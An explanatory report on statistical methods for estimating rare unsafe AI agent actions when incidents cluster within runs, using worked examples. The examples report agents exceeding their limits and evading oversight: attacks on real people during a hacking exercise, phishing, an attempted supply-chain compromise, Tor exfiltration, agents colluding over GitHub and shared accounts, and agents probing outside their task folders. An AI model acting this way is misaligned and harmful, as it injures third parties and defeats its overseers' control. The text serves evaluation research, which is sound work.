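# Estimating rare unsafe agent behaviour when incidents cluster within runs

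## What is counted, and what independence assumes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, that works through a task step by step with little or no human help. Some steps do harm, such as deleting files the agent should have kept, sending a confidential document to an outsider, or bypassing a restriction on its access. Developers and outside evaluators estimate how often this happens by giving the agent many tasks in a test environment and counting the unsafe steps, or by reviewing records of real use. When unsafe steps are rare, the estimate rests on few events, and those events tend to cluster. An agent that bypasses one restriction may bypass five more before the task ends, while hundreds of other attempts pass without trouble. The standard formulas for estimating a rare rate assume that events do not cluster. Many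 of the methods for handling clustered events come from medicine, where one patient can suffer the same side effect several times.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Papers also call it an episode, a trajectory, a rollout or a trial, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls it a sample. An action is one step within a run, such as a command or a tool call. An incident is an unsafe action, or a connected series of unsafe actions that the evaluator counts as one under a stated rule. An affected run is a run with at least one incident.

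If an agent sends the same forbidden request ten times in a row, the evaluator can record ten incidents or one, and that choice alone changes the rate by a factor of ten. The evaluator must also decide whether to count failed attempts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that the agent executed, not those it merely proposed or that a safeguard blocked. It also excludes from the denominator any run in which the judges found no violation but left some judgement open. An evaluator who cares more about the agent's tendencies than about the damage could reasonably count blocked attempts too, and would then report a higher rate for the same behaviour.

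### Four quantities

Suppose an evaluation of N runs contains M actions, K incidents and A affected runs. Four ratios describe the unsafe behaviour, and they are useful for different decisions.

Incidents per action, K/M, can be compared between agents whose runs differ in length. A monitoring team can also use this rate to estimate how many real incidents to expect in a million tool calls. Averaging the rates of individual runs can give a very different figure. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), on the safety of AI-controlled robots, defines a collision rate by dividing collisions by time steps within each run and then averaging over the runs, which gives a short run as much weight as a long one. With one collision in a run of 10 steps and none in a run of 990, that average is 5%, while the pooled rate K/M is 0.1%.

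Incidents per run, K/N, is the figure to use for planning cleanup, because multiplying it by the number of runs planned for next month gives the expected number of incidents. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must act in real time, uses a weighted form that adds collisions, hazard interactions and ten times the number of traffic violations, then divides by the number of episodes.

The share of runs affected, A/N, is the chance that someone who starts a run will get an incident. If even one incident is too many, as with a deleted customer database, this is the number to use when deciding whether to release the agent.

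The average number of incidents per affected run, K/A, determines what share of incidents a monitor can prevent by halting each run at its first incident. The monitor prevents nine in ten incidents if affected runs contain ten on average, and none if they contain one. K/A can also offer a clue to the cause. *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation*, a text on drug safety, notes that adverse-event tables generally count each subject once, although repeated events in one subject on a drug are stronger evidence that the drug caused them.

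Incidents per run equal the share of runs affected times the incidents per affected run. The same average per run can therefore come from a few incidents in each of many runs or many incidents in each of a few. Evaluators who publish A and K alongside N and M let readers calculate all four ratios. Trial statisticians mostly follow the equivalent practice. In the survey *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis*, 48 of 64 said they report both the number of participants affected and the total number of events.

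A metric's name is a poor guide to which ratio a paper reports. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in simulated email, calendar and document services, reports an "Unsafe Action Rate" of 7% to 33% for fully equipped agents. This rate is the share of safety trials that score below zero, so it counts runs rather than individual actions. A rate of 23% means that the agent did harm in 23% of runs, on tasks built to provoke harm.

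Medical reviewers call the opposite mistake a unit-of-analysis error. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, give the example of a trial that followed 157 patients for an average of two years and recorded 18 heart attacks. The rate of 5.7 per 100 patient-years is correct. But if twelve patients had one attack and three had two, only 15 patients were affected, so 18/157 is not the proportion of patients affected. In their other example, 35 participants with epilepsy had 63 seizures in total, and the same calculation would imply that 180% of them were affected.

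The choice of denominator can change the direction of a trend. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports exposure to unsafe states both per episode and per triggering event. On longer tasks, exposure per triggering event fell but exposure per episode did not, because there were more triggering events in each episode.

### The binomial and Poisson models

To get from a count to a statement about the true rate, an evaluator needs a model of how the count arises. The binomial model describes n trials, each of which either produces an event or does not. Every trial has the same probability p of an event, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. The probability of exactly k events is then

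P(X = k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The mean count is np and its variance is np(1 − p).

The Poisson model describes events over some amount of exposure, such as hours or actions, when they occur independently and at a constant rate. With an expected count of λ,

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!,

and both the mean and the variance equal λ. When p is small, np(1 − p) is almost np and the two models give nearly the same numbers, so for rare incidents the choice between them hardly matters. What matters is the independence that they share. It also allows conversion from one ratio to another: if actions are independent and each has probability p of an incident, a run of m actions is affected with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Without independence that conversion fails.

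### Exact intervals and the rule of three

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions, should capture the true value at least 95% of the time. The textbook version for a proportion, the Wald interval, takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that this interval shrinks to the single value zero when no events are observed, which is common when events are rare. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with about 600 trials and a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true value only 45% of the time, because 600 such trials produce no events with probability 55%.

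The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is calculated directly from the binomial formula. For x events in n trials, the upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer events would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which x or more events would have that probability. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, stresses that coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true p, which is why some regulators insist on exact intervals. However, exact intervals are wider. In McGrath and Burke's calculations, the exact method needs about 40% more observations than its rivals to achieve a margin of error equal to two fifths of p. That seems acceptable for a safety claim, since the error is on the cautious side.

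Often only the upper limit matters, so the whole 5% goes to that side. With zero events, the largest p compatible with the data satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logs gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the upper limit is p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. The upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%, and Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on a single such series. The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact bound is 14%. A two-sided interval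 leaves only 2.5% on the upper side and gives about 3.7/n, so a reader comparing two records with no incidents should check which convention each one follows.

Eypasch and colleagues derive the rule for n independent observations. The exact method is exact only in its arithmetic, so it does not correct a wrong n.

### Twenty incidents, spread out and packed together

In a hypothetical evaluation of 1,000 runs with 20 actions each (20,000 actions in total), 20 incidents occur. They could be spread across 20 different runs, or two runs could contain ten each.

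| | Spread over 20 runs | Packed into 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per action | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Incidents per run | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of runs affected | 2% | 0.2% |
| Exact 95% interval for that share | 1.2% to 3.1% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| Incidents per affected run | 1 | 10 |
| 95% interval for incidents per action, if actions were independent | 0.06% to 0.15% | 0.06% to 0.15% |
| 95% interval for incidents per action, with runs as the unit | 0.06% to 0.15% | about 0.01% to 0.36% |

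The exact formula for independent actions uses only the numbers 20 and 20,000, so it gives the same interval in both versions. But in the packed version, the evidence consists of two affected runs. Two affected runs in 1,000 is compatible with a rate of 0.24 to 7.2 per 1,000. At ten incidents per affected run, that makes 2.4 to 72 incidents per 20,000 actions, or 0.012% to 0.36%. This interval is nearly four times as wide as the one from the exact formula, and it still understates the uncertainty because it treats the figure of ten incidents per affected run as known when only two runs support it.

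Besides making the estimate look too precise, assuming independence can make incidents look too widespread. At a rate of 0.1% per action, it implies that 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, of 20-action runs are affected. That is right for the spread version but ten times too high for the packed one. The packed data also rule out independence, because if actions were independent, the probability of ten or more incidents in a given run would be about 2 in 10^25.

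Statisticians distinguish several departures from the simple models. Overdispersion means that counts vary more than they would if events were independent and occurred at a constant rate. In the packed version, the variance of incidents per run is about ten times the mean, whereas the Poisson model requires the two to be equal. Zero-inflation means more zero counts than the assumed distribution allows, often because some runs offered no opportunity for an incident. State dependence means that an earlier incident changes the probability of later ones. Counts per run are enough to detect overdispersion, but a model of totals cannot identify state dependence because it ignores the order of events. *Methods for analyzing recurrent and terminal events considering composite and competing endpoints* makes this point about the negative binomial model, a common replacement for the Poisson in clinical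 trials.

### Where clustering arises

Actions in one run resemble each other because they share instructions, files and everything the agent has done so far. Counting by run accounts for this resemblance, but not for the resemblance between runs.

Runs of the same task share its difficulty and whatever in it encourages unsafe actions. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this kind of clustering on task success in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*. Their 520 runs in a command-line environment covered only 13 tasks and, by their estimate, held about as much information as 30 independent runs (the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance, was 17.6). They also tested a procedure that uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, as if runs were independent, to keep an automatic judge's errors below a set limit. The procedure should exceed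 that limit at most 5% of the time, but it did so in 17.5% of cases when they resampled whole tasks from a heavily clustered set of web tasks. They could not make it fail in simulations where the truth was known, partly because it includes a margin for testing many thresholds, so the evidence against it comes from real data with few tasks and strong correlation. The correlation for unsafe actions may be weaker or stronger than for task success.

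Li and colleagues' results show how much accounting for repeated tasks can widen the interval around a safety figure. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 23% of its safety trials, which consisted of 24 tasks run five times each. If the 120 trials were independent, the Wald interval would be about 15% to 31%. Li and colleagues instead used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole tasks at random with replacement and recalculates the rate, and obtained an interval of 8% to 40%.

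Tasks can also form clusters. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that tasks within one application share menus and navigation. *AURA-Eval* (2026) derives its 1,249 test items from 152 source trajectories, so it computes its intervals by resampling those trajectories. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) identifies the most plausible violation of independence in agent evaluations as correlation among runs launched in the same batch, caused by shared infrastructure and nearly deterministic text generation.

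Resampling clusters is unreliable when there are few of them. In the packed example, 13.5% of bootstrap samples of 1,000 runs would contain neither affected run, giving an estimated incident rate of zero. In simulations of clustered test questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction to the standard error also gave intervals with too little coverage in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

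Which level to use depends on the claim. If the claim concerns only the tasks in the test, repeated runs of each task can serve as the independent units, provided that batching does not make them dependent. A claim about new tasks of the same kind needs many tasks, and extra repeats of the old ones add little. All runs of one model share that model's training, so ten thousand of them can give a precise rate for that model but still count as only one observation about agents in general. In the main comparison of *ClawsBench*, six fully equipped models had rates from 7% to 23% on identical tasks, which gives a sample size of six for a claim about models as a class.

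## Nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents built on seven models a hacking exercise. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

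AISI calls the 19 events actions, but they are incidents, in the sense that many connected steps can count as one event. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, citing the tables in AISI's technical report, lists seven events in the worst run. Phishing is one of the seven, although *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026) reports that the agent sent five deceptive emails. Pignati also reports that the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages, or about one incident per 11,000 messages.

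Most of the incidents came from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to invited users. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that incidents occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. The other two incidents occurred in one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Incidents | Share of runs affected | Exact 95% interval for that share |
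|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Clustering within runs cannot distort these intervals, because each run contributes a single yes or no. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because its 44 runs are spread over five models. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had about nine, and a model with no affected runs in nine could still have a true rate of up to 28% (the one-sided 95% bound), which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. AISI later repeated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, in answer to a direct question, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar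 results in models from other providers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

### The variance-to-mean ratio

The mean number of incidents per run is 19/122, or 0.156. In a Poisson model the variance equals the mean, so the ratio of the observed variance to the observed mean is a simple check for overdispersion. A ratio near 1 fits the Poisson model, and a ratio well above 1 means incidents cluster in some runs.

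Calculating the variance requires the count for each run. If the worst run had seven incidents, the other eight affected Mythos 5 runs had ten between them. Either two of those runs had two each and six had one, or one had three and seven had one. Under the first split, the ten affected runs have counts of 7, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, including the two incidents of GPT-5.6 Sol. The squares of these counts add up to 67. With x as the count for a run and N as the number of runs, the sample variance is

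s² = (Σx² − (Σx)²/N) / (N − 1) = (67 − 19²/122) / 121 ≈ 0.53.

The variance-to-mean ratio is 0.53/0.156, or about 3.4. The other split gives 3.5.

The figure of seven comes from a reader's comment, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Given AISI's published totals, every possible split of the 17 Mythos 5 incidents over nine runs gives overdispersion. The ratio would be 1.8 if the incidents were spread as evenly as possible, and 4.8 if one run had nine incidents and the other eight had one each.

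The number of affected runs is also evidence of clustering. A Poisson model with a mean of 0.156 incidents per run predicts that a share 1 − e^(−0.156) of runs, or about 18 of 122, will have at least one incident, but AISI found 10. If 19 incidents were spread at random across 122 runs, the probability that they would fall in ten or fewer runs would be about 6 in 100 million.

Differences between models explain only part of the clustering. Mythos 5 had far more incidents per run than the rest, but incidents also cluster within its 43 runs. When the same calculation uses only those runs, the probability of 17 incidents falling in nine or fewer runs is about 1 in 2,800, and the variance-to-mean ratio is still 3.4.

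However, that ratio depends heavily on the worst run. Without it, the ratio for the other 42 Mythos 5 runs falls to between 1.2 and 1.4, which chance alone could produce. The data are compatible with a model whose runs differ widely in how prone they are to incidents, or one whose runs are mostly alike apart from a rare extreme one. The difference matters for planning because a typical test would show moderate clustering in the first case, while in the second most tests would show almost none and an occasional one would show a great deal.

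The variance-to-mean ratio also depends on how incidents are counted. AISI describes the 19 events as a few connected behaviours and attributes most of them to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If an evaluator counted all the unsanctioned actions in a run as one incident, there would be ten incidents in ten runs, and the ratio would drop to just under 1. Evaluators who claim that incidents are overdispersed therefore need to state their counting rule.

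### What overdispersion does to the margin of error

The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by the number of runs, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Under the Poisson model the variance is 0.156, so the margin is

1.96 · √(0.156/122) ≈ 0.07 incidents per run.

With the observed variance of 0.53, it is

1.96 · √(0.53/122) ≈ 0.13.

The estimate of 0.156 thus has an interval of about 0.03 to 0.29, instead of 0.09 to 0.23. Because the variance is 3.4 times as large, the 19 incidents provide only as much information as five or six independent ones (19/3.4 ≈ 5.6).

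Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty. It relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when one run supplies more than a third of the incidents. It also treats the variance as known, although most of the estimated variance comes from that same run.

### The negative binomial model

The negative binomial model lets each run have its own rate. In the standard derivation, nature first draws a rate for the run from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, and then draws the run's incidents from a Poisson distribution with that rate. If the average rate is μ and the shape parameter of the gamma distribution is k, the counts have mean μ and

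variance = μ + μ²/k.

The first term is ordinary Poisson variation, and the second comes from differences between runs. As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the model approaches a Poisson model. When k is close to zero, most runs have a rate near zero and a few have a very high one.

The simplest way to fit k is to set this formula equal to the observed variance and solve:

k = μ² / (s² − μ) = 0.0243 / (0.529 − 0.156) ≈ 0.065.

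This estimate uses the method of moments, which matches the variance exactly, so the worst run strongly influences the result. Maximum likelihood, which finds the k that makes the whole set of counts most probable, gives about 0.077. Both values are very small, which means the risk is spread very unevenly across runs.

The model also predicts how many runs will have no incidents. The probability of a zero count is (1 + μ/k)^(−k), which is 0.918 for k = 0.077, so the model predicts 112 such runs out of 122. The next table compares the two models with the counts under the first split, in which only the worst run had more than two incidents.

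| Incidents in a run | Runs observed | Runs expected, Poisson | Runs expected, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 104.4 | 112.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 to 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| 7 or more | 1 | less than 0.000001 | 0.2 |

The negative binomial fits much better, as expected with an extra parameter to adjust. It gives about a one in five chance that 122 runs would include at least one with seven or more incidents, so the worst run is unusual instead of practically impossible. It also accounts for all 112 clean runs, so these counts don't require a zero-inflated model, which would add a separate group of runs in which no incident could happen.

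The fitted k is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.22, which corresponds to variance-to-mean ratios from 6.6 down to 1.7. Overdispersion is detectable in these data, but ten affected runs are too few to estimate its size precisely.

Like any model of totals, this one cannot distinguish runs that differ from the start from runs in which one incident leads to the next. Differences in run length can also cause overdispersion. A diagram of the worst run, reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), covers 34.5 hours. If most other runs were much shorter, part of that run's high count reflects the extra time in which incidents could occur. An analyst who knows each run's length can allow for this by modelling incidents per hour or per message, so that a run's expected count is its rate multiplied by its length.

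### Resampling whole runs

The cluster bootstrap does not require the analyst to choose a distribution. Li and colleagues resampled tasks, but here the clusters are runs. The analyst draws 122 runs with replacement, recalculates incidents per run and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

Each run must stay whole during resampling, so that the worst run's seven incidents are either all included in a sample or all left out. Resampling the 212,000 messages one by one would separate those incidents and give roughly the Poisson interval, with its margin of 0.07.

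Bootstrapping these data by resampling runs gives an interval of about 0.05 to 0.30 incidents per run. Both ends are higher than those calculated from the standard error, because the bootstrap can reflect the skew in the data.

As in the packed example, many samples miss the worst runs. About 37% leave out the single worst run, and these average only 0.10 incidents per run. Another 8% include it three times or more, and those samples largely determine the upper end of the interval. The bootstrap also cannot produce a run worse than any in the data. If one run in 500 would cause 30 incidents, a test of 122 runs will probably include no such run. The negative binomial allows for more extreme runs than those observed, but only because its formula assumes a particular shape for the tail. Its interval is about 0.07 to 0.34 when calculated on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the lower end above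 zero.

An evaluator reporting a test like this would do best to lead with the share of runs affected. Its exact interval needs no variance estimate and is the same whether the worst run had seven incidents or nine. The evaluator can then report incidents per run, with the bootstrap or negative binomial interval and the count for every affected run.

### Runs that influenced one another

All of these methods assume that runs are independent of each other. In AISI's exercise, the agents worked on separate virtual machines but could reach the same public websites. One agent posted messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and AISI reports that later agents found and used them. Pignati describes an agent that wrote ground rules for the others, such as not using up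 the shared account's quota.

An incident in one run could therefore help cause an incident in another. Suppose four of the nine affected Mythos 5 runs had incidents only because of what earlier agents had left online. The rate at which Mythos 5 starts such behaviour without help would then be 5 in 43, or 12%, instead of 21%. The higher figure would still be right for someone planning to run 43 agents side by side on the open internet, where the same contact could occur.

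Other resemblances arose without any contact. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, some agents on the harder of the exercise's two networks received the prompt written for the easier one. Pignati adds that this prompt wrongly prohibited the real way in, which left those agents with no permitted route to success. An impossible task may well make an agent more likely to use forbidden methods. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) calculates from developers' figures that out-of-scope coordination between agents was about 47 times as common on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. But AISI notes that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

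Because some runs received a faulty prompt, the share of runs with unsanctioned actions should be reported separately for runs with the right and the wrong prompt. A combined rate depends on how many runs happened to receive the wrong one, and that number has no meaning outside this exercise. Similarities between runs that come from the model itself need no such correction. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used public services to make their attack tools reachable from the internet. If the claim is about Mythos 5, the rate is supposed to reflect shared tendencies like this one.

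Even weak dependence can widen an interval substantially. If any two of m runs have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 43 runs and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.1, so the runs provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Three affected runs in 14 give an exact interval of 5% to 51%, compared with 10% to 36% for nine in 43. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. An evaluator cannot estimate the true correlation from a single batch, because anything all the runs share raises or lowers the rate of affected runs across the whole batch. The evaluator would have to repeat the exercise in several batches that cannot reach one another and compare the results.

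Dependence between runs also makes predictions about groups of agents less reliable. Bouke notes that separating agents does not make their runs independent, because they may still share an environment, a difficult task or a model. If each run has a 21% chance of being affected, the chance that at least one of three runs is affected is 51% under independence. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 21%, if all three are always affected together, to 63%, if no two are ever affected together.

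### Runs cut short, and tests chosen because something went wrong

On 28 July, monitoring alerted AISI's security staff to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. A run stopped before any incident counts as clean, though it might have had one later. An affected run that was stopped early might also have had more incidents, so its recorded count is a minimum. Both effects make the observed rates too low as estimates for runs that finish.

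Statisticians call such observations censored, and standard methods can handle them if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with what the run was about to do. Bouke makes this a condition for estimating risk from agents' logs, and asks the evaluator to fix a limit in advance. AISI stopped testing because of the worst run's use of Tor, so that run fails the condition. For agents that had no contact with it, the stop was closer to an arbitrary cut-off.

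Selection, by contrast, pushes the estimate up. The 122 runs were examined closely because one of them had set off an alarm, and a rate calculated from a test where someone noticed a problem will overstate the rate across all of AISI's tests. iTnews reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour. A rate for AISI's testing in general would have to include those runs in the denominator and whatever the scan finds in the numerator.

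Neither rate would apply to the tests AISI runs now. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring during runs, changes to evaluation design and tighter limits on internet access. The July figures come from runs in which Mythos 5 had an open internet connection, no filters and, in some cases, the wrong prompt.

### When agents share a channel

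In AISI's exercise, contact between runs was a side effect of open internet access, but agents can also organise it more thoroughly. Bouke describes agents in a developer's internal testing that built an improvised message board and broke into another company's production systems. This was apparently the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. SC Media contrasts that attack with the AISI case because the OpenAI agents exploited weaknesses in their test environment.

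When agents share a message board, the number of affected runs can grow without adding evidence. Suppose one agent posts a stolen password and 99 others use it. The evaluator can correctly report 100 affected runs, which matters for the cleanup, but an exact interval that treated them as 100 independent events would be far too narrow, because they all result from one discovery. The whole group of agents that could read the board counts as one independent observation.

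The same reasoning applies when no incidents occur. By the rule of three, 500 independent runs without an incident give an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of runs affected. If all 500 agents share a channel, the evaluator has only one group without an incident, which is compatible with a 95% chance of an incident in the next group. The bound may be much tighter, since agents that share a channel still make some decisions separately, but how much tighter depends on the strength of the dependence, which the evaluator cannot estimate from a single group.

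Bouke proposes testing whether a channel adds to the risk by comparing agents that can share findings against agents that cannot, with the same total number of attempts for both sets. The comparison needs many separate groups of each kind. Sharing might spread a forbidden shortcut, but it might also help the agents finish the task by permitted means, so whether it raises or lowers the risk has to be tested.

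## Two hundred agents followed over 18 tasks each

In AISI's exercise, one run could affect another only through the public internet. Keeping notes links an agent's runs more directly, because the agent can reread in one run what it wrote in the last. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, studied 200 note-keeping agents with the methods epidemiologists use to follow groups of patients. The agents ran on nine models from five developers. Each worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order and carried a notebook from task to task, for a total of 3,600 runs in 200 chains of 18.

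Jiang and Colditz looked for probing, their term for acting beyond the assignment. An agent probes if it lists or opens anything outside its task folder, searches the system, inspects the machine's settings or command history, tries something the environment blocks, or uses private information it has found. This is a much lower threshold than the attacks on real people in AISI's exercise, and many of these acts would do no damage. They used fixed rules to score every command in the logs. A language model rated every run separately and agreed with the rules about probing in 98.4% of them, and Jiang and Colditz settled the other 58 or so by hand. A human reviewer agreed with the rules in all 50 runs checked, though by the rule of three that still allows an error rate of up to 6%.

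Agents probed in 641 runs, or 17.8%. The scoring follows each run only up to its first probe, so this is a count of affected runs, not of incidents. All 641 runs came from 72 of the 200 agents.

### 194 agents expected, 72 observed

If runs were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of probing, an agent would get through all 18 tasks without probing with probability

(1 − 0.178)^18 ≈ 0.029.

About six of the 200 agents would then stay clean and 194 would probe at least once, but 128 stayed clean. Differences between tasks cannot explain this, because all agents faced the same tasks. If probing were more likely on some tasks than others but runs were still independent, we would expect slightly more than 194 agents to probe. So either the agents differed in how prone they were to probe, or their early runs affected their later ones.

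Here the cluster is the agent, whose 18 runs share a model and a notebook, and each run is one observation.

### Intraclass correlation, design effect and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. For a yes-or-no outcome with overall rate p,

ρ = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where P(both) is the probability that two runs by the same agent are both affected. At ρ = 0, an agent's behaviour in one run gives no information about its other runs. At ρ = 1, an agent probes either in all of its runs or in none. Equivalently, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

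If every agent has m runs, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which equals the variance of the counts per agent divided by the variance independent runs would give. Jiang and Colditz do not report how often each agent probed, but their totals set a minimum for the design effect.

1. The counts vary least if the 72 agents probed equally often, in 641/72 ≈ 8.903 runs each, while the other 128 have a count of zero.
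2. The variance across the 200 agents is then 8.903² × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 18.26, since 36% of agents probed and 64% did not.
3. Independent runs would give a variance of 18 × 0.178 × 0.822 ≈ 2.634.
4. The design effect is 18.26/2.634 ≈ 6.9.
5. Solving 1 + 17ρ = 6.9 gives ρ ≈ 0.35.
6. The effective sample size is 3,600/6.9, or about 520 independent runs.

If some of the 72 agents probed more often than others, as they surely did, the design effect is larger and the effective sample size smaller. In the most uneven split, 33 agents would have probed in all 18 of their runs, one agent in nine runs, and 38 agents in one run each. The design effect would then be 16.6, ρ would be 0.92, and the 3,600 runs would hold as much information as 217 independent ones.

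The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 16.6% to 19.1% for the rate of affected runs. A design effect of 6.9 makes the interval √6.9 ≈ 2.6 times as wide, or 14.5% to 21.1%, which is the narrowest interval these totals can support.

Adding tasks would barely help. As m grows, the effective sample size of one cluster approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.35, that limit is 2.9 independent runs per agent, and 18 tasks already provide 2.6. Doubling the number of tasks would increase the effective sample size by about 5%, whereas doubling the number of agents would double it. The same limit applies when a language model judges one item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Asking a judge model ten times whether a run contained an incident is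 therefore a poor substitute for a second kind of check.

### The beta-binomial model

The negative binomial model suits counts with no upper limit. When each agent has a fixed number of runs, the corresponding model is the beta-binomial. Each agent draws its own probability of probing from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its affected runs then follow a binomial distribution with that probability. The model implies

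mean = α/(α + β), ρ = 1/(α + β + 1),

and the probability that an agent has no affected run in m is the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to m − 1.

Two published figures, a mean of 17.8% and a 64% share of clean agents, are enough to fit the beta-binomial model, giving α ≈ 0.086 and β ≈ 0.40. These values imply ρ ≈ 0.67, a design effect of about 12.5 and an effective sample size of about 290, well inside the limits above. The interval for the rate of affected runs becomes 13.4% to 22.2%.

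When both parameters are below 1, the beta distribution is U-shaped, with most agents almost never probing and a few almost always probing. The fitted model predicts that about ten agents probed in every one of their 18 runs. Jiang and Colditz plan to release the full logs, so readers will be able to check this. If the prediction is wrong, so is the estimate of 0.67, which depends on the assumed shape, unlike the minimum of 0.35.

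### Clustered standard errors and the link with curiosity

An analyst who has the count for each cluster can do without an assumed distribution. The clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

SE² = (1/n²) · Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )²,

where s_ic is the score of observation i in cluster c, s̄ is the overall average and n is the total number of observations. If observations in a cluster are independent, their deviations largely cancel. If they resemble each other, the deviations pile up and the standard error grows. With the 641 affected runs shared equally among 72 agents, the formula gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.6, which matches the design effect of 6.9.

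*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this method from the social sciences to language model evaluation. Many benchmarks contain several questions about the same passage, or the same question in several languages. On three such benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the naive ones. The largest ratio corresponds to a design effect of about nine.

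Generalized estimating equations (GEE) apply the same idea to regression. The analyst chooses a working assumption about how observations in a cluster are correlated, estimates the regression under it, and calculates the standard errors from the deviations observed in each cluster. With many clusters, the standard errors are valid even if the working assumption is wrong. Jiang and Colditz used the simplest assumption, independence, and clustered by agent.

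Jiang and Colditz tested whether agents that open files they don't need are more likely to go on to probe. Each agent knew which files in its folder the task required, and had no instruction to open or avoid the others. They counted opening an unneeded file as curiosity, which occurred in 834 runs by 110 agents. After adjusting for the model, the task and the number of commands already issued, they found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high for an agent that had been curious earlier in the same task as for one that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Odds are p/(1 − p), so an odds ratio of 1.96 would raise a 10% probability to 18%. If the link is causal, they estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent 25% of probing (5% to 38%).

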